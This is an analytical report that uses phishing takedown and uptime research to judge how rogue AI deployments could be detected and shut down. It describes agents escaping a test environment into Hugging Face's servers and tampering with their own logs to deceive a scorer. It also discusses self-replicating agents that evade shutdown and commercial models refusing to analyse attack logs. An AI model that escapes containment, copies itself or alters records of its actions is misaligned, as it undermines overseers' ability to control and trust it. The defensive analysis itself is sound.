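# What phishing takedown records reveal about the feasibility of shutting down rogue AI deployments

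## What a takedown is and what a rogue AI deployment consists of

Phishing uses a fraudulent website, typically a copy of a bank's login page, to collect passwords and other personal details from people who mistake it for the real one. Banks and other impersonated companies respond mainly with takedowns. In a takedown, a company that controls part of a harmful site's infrastructure, such as the firm that rents out the machine it runs on, removes or disconnects the site, usually at defenders' request. For about twenty years, researchers have measured the uptime of phishing sites, meaning how long a site stays reachable after a stated starting event. They have done similar work on servers that spread malware and on botnets, which are networks of hijacked machines controlled by one operator.

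A rogue AI deployment is a running AI system that others need to stop, either because its operator misuses it or because it runs without anyone's authorisation. Defenders have had much less practice at stopping these, and there is no timing data comparable to the phishing data. The older security records are therefore the nearest evidence on how such an effort might go, but any conclusion about AI drawn from them is an inference because they describe websites and hijacked computers.

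### How a website reaches a visitor

A fraudster who wants a convincing address buys a domain name that resembles the bank's from a registrar, a company that sells domain names and can suspend them. A registry is the organisation that keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com. The page is stored on a machine at a hosting provider, a company that supplies the machines or network a site or program runs on. Machines on the internet find each other using numbers called IP addresses, and the domain name system (DNS) is the distributed directory that translates domain names into these numbers.

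Victims usually arrive through a link in a spam email. When someone clicks it, the browser sends the site's name to a resolver, a lookup server that often belongs to the person's internet provider. The resolver finds the matching IP address in the directory and returns it, and the browser connects to the machine at that address and downloads the page. Many fraudsters don't buy a name. *Examining the Impact of Website Take-down on Phishing* (Moore and Clayton, 2007) describes how they put their pages on free webspace or, more often, on a hijacked machine that already has an address, such as the server of a half-abandoned blog.

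The hosting provider can delete the page or disconnect the machine. The registrar or the registry can suspend the domain name, which then stops working for everybody. Moore and Clayton wrote that either step was enough for an ordinary phishing site of that period, so long as the domain was used only for phishing.

Suspending a domain name is the less precise of these tools. ICANN coordinates the domain name system, and the *Report on an Interoperable Approach to Addressing Abuse Handling in the DNS* (2021) from its security advisory committee, SSAC, explains that a registrar cannot remove a single page and has to disable the entire domain, including its email and every other name beneath it. That does little harm when a fraudster bought the domain the day before. But a small business with a hacked website could lose everything it runs online, so the committee suggests that people who report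 a hacked site go first to its owner and its hosting provider. Suspension also leaves the page on its server, so a fraudster can probably make it available again by pointing a new name at the same machine.

An AI system may not need a domain name. A model endpoint, which is a network address that accepts requests and returns a model's output, can work from a bare IP address, and a program that only makes outgoing connections does not need a name that others can look up. In these cases the registrar has nothing useful to suspend, and the hosting provider matters far more. This is an inference from how the DNS works, not a measured result.

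ICANN's contracts, however, have required registrars and registries to mitigate or disrupt DNS abuse since amendments in 2024, according to ICANN GAC's *DNS Abuse Mitigation*, a June 2026 briefing for government representatives. ICANN GNSO's *Preliminary Issue Report on DNS Abuse Mitigation* (2025) gives the contractual definition of that abuse as malware, botnets, phishing, pharming (redirecting people to a fraudulent site without their knowledge) and spam that delivers any of the other four. Under this definition, a phishing campaign run by an AI agent would count as DNS abuse, but an agent running without authorisation would not by itself. Hosting providers have no direct or formal relationship with ICANN. Their own policies, local law and industry standards govern how they handle abuse, according to DNIB, a publication on the domain name industry.

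Defenders usually start with an abuse notice, a report asking a hosting provider or registrar to act against a harmful customer or machine. The recipient's options depend partly on its contract with that customer. ICANN's Security and Stability Advisory Committee (SSAC) called this a major barrier in a 2021 report, because a provider that acts would break its own contract unless its terms of service allow the step or a court or other authority orders it. Seven committee members dissented, pointing out that providers write their own terms and that GoDaddy, the largest registrar, reserves the right to cancel accounts and domain names at its "sole and absolute discretion". The dissent seems more relevant to AI, since a cloud company can write its terms in advance to let it switch off a suspicious agent.

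### Removal and blocking

Defenders who cannot get a site taken down can still try to keep people away from it. One way is to use a blocklist, a shared list of harmful addresses that browsers and networks refuse to open. All the major email providers, all the major web browsers and some public resolvers use blocklists, according to *SAC127* (Aaron, 2026), a presentation of the ICANN committee's later work on blocking.

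Blocking is fast because software compiles many of the lists and networks can load them immediately, but its protection is incomplete. Lists become outdated and contain mistakes, and a block at one resolver has no effect on people who use another. Aaron reports that about 21% of users worldwide rely on public resolvers, and switching to one takes little skill. Takedown is slower and its outcome varies by provider, but when it works, it stops the harm for everyone, including people whose software doesn't check any list.

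For phishing the difference can be small, because a fake bank page harms only people who open it. An AI agent that sends its own messages or attacks other machines doesn't need visitors to do harm. A blocklist could presumably shield some of its targets, and might cut it off from services it depends on, but the agent would keep running. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), a proposed framework for emergencies with AI systems outside human control, draws a similar distinction between containment, which stops the system from operating freely, and neutralisation, which eliminates the threat. If responders lift containment without having neutralised the system, it can operate freely again. Suspending a phishing domain but leaving its page on the server is a similar mistake on a smaller scale.

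### Three kinds of rogue AI deployment

An AI model is a file of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run the model. Running a large model at useful speed requires specialised chips called accelerators, usually GPUs. An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it act over many steps, such as running commands, opening web pages or sending email. Cases in which other people need to stop an agent differ mainly in who holds the weights and who controls the machines it runs on.

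Often the person misusing a model is a customer who opens an account with an AI company, paying honestly or with a stolen card, and uses the model for fraud or hacking. The weights stay on machines that the company owns or rents, and every request passes through the company's model endpoint. The company can close the account at any time, though the customer can try to open another.

Other misusers have no account of their own and use somebody else's access without permission. Some use a stolen key, the secret string of characters that an AI company uses to recognise a customer's software, and leave the real customer with the bill. Others send requests to a model server that its owner has connected to the internet without a password. In both cases, the legitimate owner would presumably want the misuse to end.

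A self-hosted agent runs from its own copy of a model's weights, on machines that it or its operator controls. The copy may be stolen or downloaded from a developer that publishes its weights. The agent's requests to the model don't pass through an AI company, so no AI company can refuse them.

| | Model weights | Accelerators | Network connection | Money or credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused account | Stay with the AI company | Owned or rented by the AI company | A link to the company's model endpoint | An account and a means of payment, genuine or fraudulent |
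| Stolen key | Stay with the AI company | Owned or rented by the AI company | A link to the company's model endpoint | Another customer's key; that customer pays |
| Unprotected model server | On the server | Controlled by the server's owner | A link to the open server | Only the server's address; its owner pays |
| Self-hosted agent | Its own copy | Rented, owned or hijacked | A link from its machines to whatever it acts on | Money for machines and power, or access to hijacked ones |

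Self-hosted agents may or may not have a human operator. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), which reports self-replication experiments, distinguishes agents that people deploy deliberately from agents that spread on their own. It finds that agents spreading on their own would face extra obstacles if they ran on a leading model, because they would have to smuggle out or recreate the model's weights and might need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the case without an operator "rogue replication", in which a group of agents copies itself, secures computing power, evades shutdown and keeps running after the task it was deployed for has ended, and no party has the authority to shut down every copy.

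An agent in that position would have to do the work an operator normally does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists this work as earning money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies on new systems, and adapting to security measures. It predicts that shutting down servers will become ineffective once an AI can do all this reliably, which assumes that copying outpaces removal. Each task also requires dealing with someone who can receive an abuse notice, such as a payment service or a company that rents out machines.

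Gruetzemacher gives a longer list of needs: data centers, networks, power, factories and robots. He argues that an advanced AI would need all five to function at global scale, though it could sustain itself locally with only some of them. Factories and robots matter for a system that aims to keep running without human maintenance. For an agent on rented servers, the four needs in the table are the ones that matter in practice.

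AI companies are also building ways to stop their own agents. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, from September 2026, describes layers of such defences, including a product from the Salesforce subsidiary MuleSoft that blocks the credentials an agent needs. It also reports that large systems run across many computers and so cannot be shut off at a single point. These tools are for an organisation that wants to stop an agent and controls the systems it uses. Takedowns are for those without that control, so this report uses the term "rogue AI deployment" more broadly than the evaluation group METR does. METR's 2026 report, as discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, concerns deployments that AI models might start inside the companies that build them.

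### The 2026 warning and the replies to it

The question became prominent in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower development of AI capabilities. He based part of his case on an incident in July, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, accepted that the economic damage had been minimal. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of more capable agents with similar faults might be able to seize control of the whole internet through a "persistent botnet", with damage that could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

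Some critics objected to the description of the incident. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," the Columbia University computer scientist Vishal Misra told the Associated Press (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Misra said that the test environments had extremely lax security and that the agents communicated with each other because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne, who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the break-in negligence. Sabin (2026) adds in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* that the agents' safety classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous behaviour, were switched off for the test.

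This objection is relevant to who was at fault and how to prevent a repeat, but less so to removal. Whether an agent on somebody else's server is following a badly chosen instruction or pursuing aims of its own, it runs on the same machine under the same hosting provider, and the people it harms need it stopped.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told Sabin that a traditional botnet is cheap to run, while a swarm of AI agents needs models and computing power. A company that sells access to a model can monitor the activity and cut it off. That control doesn't extend to openly published models, but the attacker still has to pay for computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the most capable models need massive data centers and that few places in the world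 could host a runaway copy.

By contrast, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described to Ortutay an agent that rents outside hardware or uses machines without their owners' knowledge. "So now there's no one to turn you off," Aguirre said. A rented machine still has a hosting provider that can disconnect it, so this is not literally true. But the one company that was already watching the agent no longer is, so someone else has to notice it, identify the host and persuade the host to act. Phishing defenders have done these tasks for two decades.

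Lee's leash also has limits, because users can switch models. Sabin reports that, according to Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, malicious users have in a number of cases met the safeguards on the company's Claude models and switched to openly published ones. They can then host the model themselves, leaving no account for a company to close. Thickstun's argument is strongest for the largest models and applies much less to smaller ones that run on a few accelerators.

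### Where the comparison is weak

A phishing site differs from an AI deployment in at least three ways that affect how far the takedown records apply. First, a phishing site earns nothing until strangers receive the link, and some of them, or their spam filters, report it. A self-hosted agent may have no reason to reveal where it runs, so defenders could take far longer to find it, and phishing uptimes counted from the first report exclude that search time. Second, phishing sites are easy to replace. The pages that Moore and Clayton monitored in spring 2007 were entirely static, and a fraudster could copy the files to another hijacked machine. A large model needs scarce accelerators, which should make a removed deployment harder to replace, although a new account or another stolen key may cost a misuser almost nothing. Third, a phishing page stays where its operator put it while the abuse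 notice waits to be read. An agent might use those hours to copy itself elsewhere. It need not have rebelled to do so, since agents already pursue assigned goals in ways their operators did not foresee, as Scientific American reported in 2026. The need for accelerators favours the defender, while concealment and independent action favour the deployment. The balance probably differs between a misused account and a self-hosted agent, and we cannot determine it from phishing records alone.

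## How long harmful sites stay up

Published uptimes for phishing sites range from about an hour to more than eleven days. Much of that spread comes from researchers defining the start and end of a site's life differently.

### How researchers measure uptime

An uptime study starts with a feed, a constantly updated list of addresses that people or security companies have reported as phishing. A program visits each address repeatedly and records the response. The researchers also have to choose an event to count from. They need a rule for declaring a site dead as well, because working servers sometimes fail for a few minutes.

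Moore and Clayton took their reports from PhishTank, a website where volunteers submit and check suspected phishing addresses, and measured each site's lifetime from when PhishTank first learnt of it. Their program tested every site twice an hour, so they could date removals to within about 30 minutes. It stopped testing a site as soon as the server returned a 404 error, which meant the page no longer existed, but kept retrying for at least 48 hours after a timeout or other temporary failure. Because the pages were static, they also counted any significant change of content as a removal.

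The published uptimes exclude sites that were already dead at the first visit, because the researchers couldn't tell a removed phishing page from a mistyped address. Many reports fell into this group. The uptimes therefore omit the fastest removals and probably overstate how long a typical site lasted.

The choice of starting event can matter even more. Banks and takedown companies can only count from the moment they learn of a site. In *Temporal Correlations between Spam and Phishing Websites*, Moore, Clayton and Stern (2009) searched for earlier spam linking to sites that first appeared in their feeds in the last week of September 2008. Ordinary phishing sites lasted 52 hours on average, with a median of 18 hours, when counted from the first report. Starting the count at the first spam email that linked to the site, if that came earlier, raised the average to 134 hours and the median to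 30. The researchers could match only about a tenth of the ordinary sites to spam, and their archive was more likely to miss small campaigns, so the gap may differ for phishing as a whole.

These sites went unreported for days even though their operators advertised them by mass email. The uncounted time before a report would presumably be even longer for an AI agent that advertises nothing.

It can also be hard to tell when a site has gone. *Bank Phishing Sites Show Fake 'Suspended' Pages to Evade Takedowns* (Arghire, 2026) reported in November on more than 200 sites that showed the fraudulent page to first-time visitors and a fake suspension notice to returning ones. Under Moore and Clayton's rule, such a site would count as removed at the second visit, half an hour after the first. Help Net Security's *Fake bank websites play dead to evade security scanners* describes a fake bank site that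 looked offline when researchers typed in its address but displayed a login page when they arrived from a search result. Even a genuine error message can be ambiguous. *Measuring & Attributing Disruption* (2026), a presentation from the NetBeacon Institute, a non-commercial body that tracks phishing removals, notes that when a server refuses a visit, the hosting provider may have suspended the account or the site may be blocking visitors from the checker's location.

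Recent uptime figures may therefore be too low. The same mistake seems possible with a model endpoint, which could reject a defender's test request and still respond to its operator. Confirmation from the hosting provider that it has disconnected the machine would be better evidence of a shutdown than a failed test request.

### The 2007 results

Moore and Clayton collected 15,030 reports of ordinary phishing sites over eight weeks between February and April 2007. After they removed duplicates and dead sites, 1,695 remained. They separately counted the longer-lasting sites of one gang that spread its pages over many machines. The ordinary sites had a median uptime of 19.52 hours, but a few long-lived sites pulled the mean up to 61.69 hours. Within a day of the report, 57% were gone, while 28% lasted more than two days and one was still up after seventeen weeks.

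The uptimes fit a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Two numbers describe the curve. For the natural logarithm of uptime in hours, the average (μ) was 3.011 and the standard deviation (σ), a measure of spread, was 1.467. The median and the mean follow from these:

median = e^μ = e^3.011 ≈ 20.3 hours

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2) = e^4.087 ≈ 59.6 hours

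Both are close to the measured values. The spread σ affects the mean but not the median, so if typical sites come down faster but the slow ones still take as long as before, the median can fall a lot while the mean barely changes.

The share of sites still up after t hours is 1 − Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For one day, ln 24 is about 3.178, so z is (3.178 − 3.011)/1.467, or about 0.11. The formula therefore gives 45% still up, compared with a measured share of 43%. For one week, or 168 hours, z is about 1.44 and the formula gives 7.5% still up.

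The same fit implies that a site becomes less likely to be removed the longer it stays up. About 55% of sites disappear on the first day and 39% of the survivors on the second, but a site that has lasted a full week has only a 16% chance of disappearing on the eighth day. The fit also implies that the 7.5% of sites that last more than a week account for about half of the total hours all sites spend online.

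The second result depends heavily on how well the fitted curve matches the longest-lived sites. The curve differed from the data by at most about three percentage points, and a standard statistical test did not reject the lognormal shape. But three points would be a large error for a group that makes up only 7.5% of sites.

Moore and Clayton attribute the lognormal shape to the number of independent conditions that must all hold before a site comes down. Someone has to detect the site, and removal also depends on whether the hosting company is used to removing phishing pages and whether the bank has a working relationship with the local police. A lognormal distribution appears when many independent factors multiply, because the logarithm of a product is a sum, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. For example, if an inexperienced host triples the delay and a language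 barrier doubles it, a site with both problems lasts six times as long. The explanation is plausible, but a good fit does not prove it, since other processes can produce similar curves.

Stopping a self-hosted AI agent would also require several parties to act, so removal times would probably be similarly uneven. If so, the average response time would be a poor guide to the worst cases. If an agent were still running a week after the first abuse notice, sending the same company a second notice would probably achieve less than going to a different company or to a court. Both points are inferences from the phishing data.

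### What had changed by 2025

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) tracked 286,237 phishing addresses over five months in *7 Days Later*. The addresses came from the Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association that gathers reports from banks, internet providers and security companies. Their program opened each address in a real browser every 30 minutes and stopped checking it after three failures in a row.

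| | Measured in 2007 | Published in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,695 sites | 286,237 addresses |
| Starting event | First report to PhishTank | Detection through the APWG feed |
| Rule for declaring a site dead | 404 error or changed page at once; other failures after at least 48 hours | Three failed visits in a row, over 90 minutes |
| Median uptime | 19.52 hours | 5.46 hours |
| Mean uptime | 61.69 hours | 54.04 hours |
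| Still up after 4.5 days | About 13%, from the lognormal fit | About 12%, from published shares |

The median fell by about 72%, but the mean fell by only about 12%. The last row shows that the share of sites that outlasted 4.5 days also changed little. Lee and colleagues report this share separately for sites that Google's blocklist caught and sites that it missed, and the combined share is about 12%. The 2007 fit gives almost the same proportion. The typical phishing site now disappears much sooner, but the minority that stays up for more than 4.5 days seems to be about as large as before.

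The two samples aren't strictly comparable. They come from different feeds, which list sites after different delays. The 2007 figures count distinct sites and exclude the gang with the more durable hosting, while the 2025 figures count addresses of every kind. The newer study also counted a site as down sooner, although only 3.2% of its addresses came back after three failed visits.

The median uptime can also fall without any improvement by defenders. In a subset of 90,356 domains, Lee and colleagues found that 67% ended with the domain name no longer found in the DNS and 27% with a missing page. Either can happen because a company acted on an abuse notice or because the fraudster deleted the site. Sites that imitated the US Postal Service had a median uptime of 1.76 hours, compared with 8.68 hours for imitations of Facebook, and the researchers suggest that fraudsters run parcel-delivery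 scams as fast, aggressive attacks. If short campaigns like these have become more common, the median would fall even if hosting providers responded no faster than before.

The 2025 mean is also uncertain because it conflicts with other figures in the same paper. The separate means for sites on and off Google's blocklist combine to about 40 hours, but the paper reports 54. The program visited each address an average of 9.58 times, which would cover less than five hours at one visit every half hour. The mean could instead be too low, because monitoring may usually have stopped after about a month, which would cut off the longest-lived sites. For nine of the ten most-imitated brands, the longest uptime was between 29 and 34 days. Most of these problems would not erase the large fall in the median, but the 12% fall in the mean is only a rough figure.

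Lee and colleagues also looked for features that help a site stay up. Sites whose appearance changed more than 100 times had a median uptime of about 17 days, compared with 1.93 hours for those that changed once, and the researchers concluded that visual changes help sites avoid detection. But the sites could equally have changed more often because they stayed up longer. The program visited each site every half hour, so it could record 100 changes only if a site stayed up for at least 50 hours.

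### When the domain name outlasts the page

*Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (Lim, Mok and colleagues, 2025) reports much longer times for domain names. It covers 690,502 phishing domains that blocklists recorded between July 2021 and October 2024. On average, 11.5 days passed between a domain's detection and its last appearance in the zone file, the registry's list of active names. The average was 23 days for squatted names, which imitate a brand's address with a misspelling or an extra character.

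The 11.5-day figure is much longer than the figures in hours mostly because the researchers timed domain names rather than web pages. A hosting provider can delete a fraudulent page within hours and leave its domain name registered. The name then leads to nothing harmful, although the fraudster may be able to point it at a new server. The archives the researchers used also store zone files only once a day, too infrequently to time a site that lasts an afternoon. Part of the gap also comes from comparing a mean with a median. The 11.5-day mean is about fifty times the 5.46-hour median that Lee and colleagues reported, but only about five times their mean of 2.25 days.

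Deregistration is a poor measure of success for some kinds of phishing. Lim and colleagues classed 66.1% of the domains as registered for malicious purposes and the rest as hacked legitimate sites. The owner of a hacked site will normally want to keep the domain after cleaning up the server. Other phishing pages sit on website builders and similar platforms, which own the domain. Nearly a third of the 29,300 phishing indicators in CircleID's *Phishing Has Moved Below the Registrable Domain, but Abuse Policy Has Not* involved hosting platforms. A study of domain registrations can't show how quickly those pages disappear.

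For a self-hosted AI agent, which may not need a domain name at all, page uptimes are probably the better guide.

### Figures from 2026

The average phishing campaign lasted 48.3 days in the last quarter of 2025 and 22 days in the second quarter of 2026, according to data from the internet company Akamai reported in *Scams overtake phishing as attacks grow shorter-lived* (Lagonsin, 2026). A campaign can use many sites, and Akamai found that replacements sometimes appeared within hours of a takedown. The median single site could therefore last only a few hours even when campaigns average 22 days.

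Companies that handle removals publish their own figures. The registrar NiceNIC (2026) reported an average response time of 2.0 days for April and said it had paused 79.1% of the 10,314 domains named in complaints. Netcraft's *Your Phishing Takedown Program Looks Active. But Is It Protecting Anyone?* advertises a median takedown time of 33 minutes, which the company credits to channels that hosts already trust and prioritise. This figure covers one firm's cases, and the firm has a commercial reason to publish it. *INFERMAL* (2025), an academic experiment with registrars, also found very short times, with phishing domains staying up for little more than an hour on average.

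Independent figures may come from the NetBeacon Institute, which as of June 2026 planned to publish median times to mitigation, its term for action against a harmful site. It runs two measuring systems. One checks for changes to the domain for seven days and stops when it detects the first action. The other also monitors the page's content and keeps checking for 30 days, even after a site appears to be gone, so it is more likely to detect a site that comes back.

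### Whether long-lived sites still do harm

Uptime matters because phishing sites seem to keep attracting victims while they stay online. Moore and Clayton studied visitor logs that some hacked servers had left open to the public. They estimated that a site collected details from about 18 victims if it came down within a day of being reported, and from about 8 more on each later day. The estimate is rough because only twenty sites had usable daily records. One fake PayPal page, on the website of the Niger Water Basin Authority, received responses steadily for a month and a half.

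The 2008 spam records provide a second test. Moore and colleagues found that 35% of ordinary phishing sites still up a week after detection appeared in new spam before they came down. None of the sites that survived for more than a month did, although some stayed online for up to four months. Only 3% of the spam for ordinary sites went out more than a day after detection. As the researchers concluded, the slowest takedowns still prevent some harm. But the few sites that account for half of all uptime probably account for much less than half of the victims.

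The harm from a phishing page fades once its operator stops advertising it, but the same may not be true of rogue AI. An agent that finds its own targets could do as much damage in its fourth week as in its first, or more if it had gained money or access. The few rogue deployments that stay up for a long time would then cause a larger share of the total harm than long-lived pages do in phishing. This is an inference from how such agents might work, and no records of long-running rogue deployments exist to test it.

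## Finding the target

Most published uptimes leave out the time before a phishing site first appears in a feed. Researchers have also measured this earlier period. In a study of one heavily impersonated company, most victims were phished during that period.

### How defenders find a phishing site

Many phishing sites are found because somebody reports the email that advertised them. Customers of one large financial company forwarded 68,502 emails to it in September 2019, as Oest, Zhang and colleagues report in *Sunrise to Sunset* (2020). Email providers also run spam filters that detect suspicious links without a complaint, and some hosting providers scan their own machines for hacked pages.

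The addresses then go into feeds. For their 2009 study of spam, Moore and colleagues used feeds from PhishTank, the APWG, a brand that phishers often impersonated and two takedown companies. The takedown companies had merged many other feeds and added addresses they found by monitoring phishing email themselves.

Feeds contain mistakes, so an address has to be checked before it goes on a blocklist. Usually a program called a crawler loads the page and looks for phishing content. If it finds any, browsers show a warning instead of the page. Fraudsters can delay the warning by showing crawlers a harmless page. If the fraudulent page is on a hacked website, the blocklist should cover only that page.

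*PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) divides a blocklist's work into discovery (learning that a suspicious address exists) and detection (correctly recognising it as phishing). Published delays can look contradictory because some studies time only one of these steps.

### Delays in finding and blocking phishing sites

Oest, Zhang and colleagues could tell when individual victims opened a phishing page because many fraudsters' pages load the logo and other images from the real company's server, which receives a request each time somebody opens the page. The researchers collected such requests at the financial company from October 2018 to September 2019 and matched them to 404,628 phishing addresses. They then looked at customers who opened one of the pages and later suffered a break-in to their account or a fraudulent transaction.

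On average, 21 hours passed between an attack's first and last victim. The address appeared in a feed 8 hours and 44 minutes after the first victim arrived, and 62.73% of the victims had visited the page by then. An hour later, attacks on people whose browsers had built-in warnings were still 72% as effective as before. The figure fell to 44% after two hours and settled below 10% after about seven. Protection therefore peaked nearly 16 hours into a 21-hour attack.

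These averages describe a typical attack, but the largest tenth of attacks accounted for 89.13% of the victims. One campaign on a hacked website ran for 259 days in 2019 and drew 145,306 recorded visits from the company's customers. The researchers also counted only events within a week of each report, which limits how much long campaigns affect the averages.

The method misses any phishing page that keeps its own copies of the images. Oest and colleagues estimated that they could see 39.1% of the known phishing hostnames targeting the company. Lee and colleagues argue that the results might therefore be biased towards certain types of attack, and cite later work in which most phishing sites did not load files from the brand they imitated. The exact hours may not hold for phishing in general, but the order of events probably does, since fraudsters usually start sending email before anyone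 can report it.

The *PhishTime* experiment measured how long blocklists take to add a site after it is reported. Over nine months, the researchers set up 2,862 harmless imitations of phishing sites and reported them to the blocklists that protect the main browsers. In the best case, simple sites were listed after an average of 55 minutes. Evasion methods that real fraudsters commonly used raised the average to as much as 2 hours and 58 minutes and made a listing up to 19% less likely. One group of more sophisticated methods kept sites off the lists entirely. Reports that included evidence such as a screenshot could speed up the listing of evasive sites.

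The researchers reported the test sites, so defenders did not have to find them. Checking took about one to three hours in this experiment, while real attacks took almost nine hours to appear in a feed. This suggests that defenders around 2019 needed longer to find a phishing site than to check it, although the two studies used different sites.

Lee and colleagues (2025) found much longer delays when they compared their 286,237 addresses with Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist used by Chrome, Safari and Firefox. Google listed only 18.4% of them, after an average of 4.5 days. The listed sites stayed up for about 56 hours on average, roughly half the average delay, so many of the warnings must have appeared after the page had gone. Lee and colleagues report that 83.93% of phishing sites were already down before Google detected them.

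Discovery probably explains much of the difference between the 4.5-day delay and the 55 minutes in *PhishTime*. In *PhishTime*, Google received a direct report of every test site. According to Lee and colleagues, Google does not have access to the APWG feed, so it had to find the addresses in that feed some other way. The difference may also partly reflect the several years between the studies, and a few very late listings can raise an average considerably.

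### Takedown companies that did not share their lists

Phishing defenders have long lacked information that other defenders had. In 2008, banks often hired specialist companies to remove sites that imitated them. These companies claimed to do this within a few hours, but Moore and Clayton kept measuring average lifetimes of a few days. They found an explanation when they compared the feeds from two of the companies.

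Each company collected addresses of sites that imitated banks, including the other's clients, but did not share them with the other. If company A found a site imitating a client of company B, B might not know the site existed, even though B had the contract to remove it. Harvard Magazine's *Tyler Moore explains how the bad guys take over personal computers* quotes Moore as saying that more than a third of the pages impersonating banks were unknown to the company with the contract to remove them.

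The researchers monitored all the sites over six months, according to the abstract of their paper in CircleID's *$300 Million Annual Loss Due to Non-Cooperation in Fight Against Phishing*. Sites lasted about five days longer when the responsible company never learned of them, and about two days longer when it learned late. Both figures come from Clayton's 2008 blog summary of the study, Light Blue Touchpaper's *Non-cooperation in the fight against phishing*. He called it "somewhat of a mystery" that the sites unknown to the company came down at all, and guessed that people had reported them directly to internet providers.

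The effect was especially clear for phishing pages on free webspace. Clayton (2008) compared 395 such sites in a set of September slides, *Co-operating to tackle "phishing"*. The 240 that the impersonated brand knew about lasted 4.3 hours on average, while the 155 it didn't know about lasted 114.7 hours. Multiplying each average by the number of sites shows that the unknown sites, 39% of the sample, accounted for about 95% of the total time online.

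This comparison was observational. A site that one company misses may also be harder for others to find, or may have a slower hosting provider. But all 395 sites used the same type of hosting, and differences between providers would have to be very large to explain a gap of more than twentyfold.

Using what Clayton called a "rough and ready" model, Moore and Clayton estimated that the lack of sharing put an extra $326 million a year at risk. That is money exposed to theft, although CircleID's headline calls it a loss. In the earlier slides, almost all of the extra exposure fell on the clients of one of the two companies. That company served larger banks and missed a larger share of the sites.

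The researchers recommended that takedown companies share their feeds, as antivirus companies had shared samples of suspect code since the early 1990s. Eric Olson, a vice president at the takedown company Cyveillance, objected in a comment on the blog post. He argued that finding sites quickly takes expensive staff and technology, and that companies forced to give the results to weaker competitors would invest elsewhere. Cyveillance had an obvious interest in the outcome, but the concern about investment is reasonable. Clayton had already suggested a partial answer, a club of companies that would keep out newcomers who contributed nothing. Members would have to share their feeds but could still charge for them.

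AI companies could repeat this mistake. Each company sees only the requests made through its own accounts, and a user banned by one company can open an account with another. If the first company doesn't share what it learned, the second has to discover the misuse for itself. This is an inference from the phishing case, and nobody has measured how much longer AI misuse lasts when companies don't share what they learn.

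### What would reveal an AI deployment

A rogue AI deployment doesn't send mass emails that strangers can report, so defenders would need other signals. The AI company may notice misuse in the requests it receives. Organisations that an agent attacks may find traces in their computers' logs of connections and commands. Defenders can also scan the internet for open model endpoints, or set up decoy servers, which have no legitimate users and record anyone who tries to break in or use them. Unusual computing bills may reveal that somebody is running a model at another person's expense.

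The table shows how useful each signal would probably be. No study has compared the signals on real rogue deployments, so these judgements are inferences from what each party can observe, except for the documented cases discussed below the table.

| Signal | Misused account | Stolen key or unprotected server | Self-hosted agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's monitoring | Strong, since every request passes through the company | Useful for a stolen key; absent for an unprotected server | Absent |
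| Victims' logs | Show an attack, but not the account behind it | Show an attack, but not whose key or server is in use | Often the first sign |
| Internet scans | Little use | Find unprotected servers, but not necessarily their misuse | Work only if the agent's machine accepts incoming connections |
| Decoy servers | Record attacks on the decoy | Can also pose as unprotected model servers and record who uses them | Record attacks and the address they came from |
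| Unusual computing bills | Weak, unless the payment card is stolen | Strong, since the real customer or owner pays | Useful on hijacked machines; weak on rented ones |

An AI company can look for sudden changes in how a customer's API key is used, such as a small business starting to send thousands of requests an hour. A hosting provider has less information. It can see that a customer's accelerators are busy and that data is leaving the machine, but a legitimate AI business would look much the same.

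A company's own records can also be less reliable when the agent runs inside its systems. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the research groups METR and Redwood Research examined what OpenAI's agents had done. They told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, that the agents had made a large effort to tamper with the logs of their own actions. The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer, but the same edits could mislead a human investigator. Logs that a victim keeps on separate systems would be harder for an agent to alter unless it had broken into those as well.

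In the same incident, the victim's logs were enough to reconstruct the attack but not to identify the model that powered it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery to a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. The company then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, a job that it said would usually take days. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not whether the attacker was using a company's hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly published model with no restrictions, so it could not know whether there was an account to close.

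Safeguards on commercial models also hindered the investigation. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the logs with such models, but they refused because the material contained real attack commands. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's. The team then switched to an openly published model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

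Scans and decoys can both miss a self-hosted agent. A scan finds only machines that answer, and an agent that makes only outgoing connections does not have to answer. A decoy works only if the agent happens to choose it. Even then, the recorded address may belong to another hijacked machine that relays the traffic, so the decoy's operator would have to ask that machine's owner or hosting provider where the connection came from.

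Bills are more dependable for detecting stolen access, because whoever is charged without agreeing to pay has a reason to complain. But a customer who checks only the monthly invoice might not discover a stolen key until weeks after its first use, and an agent that pays for its own machines creates no unexpected bill.

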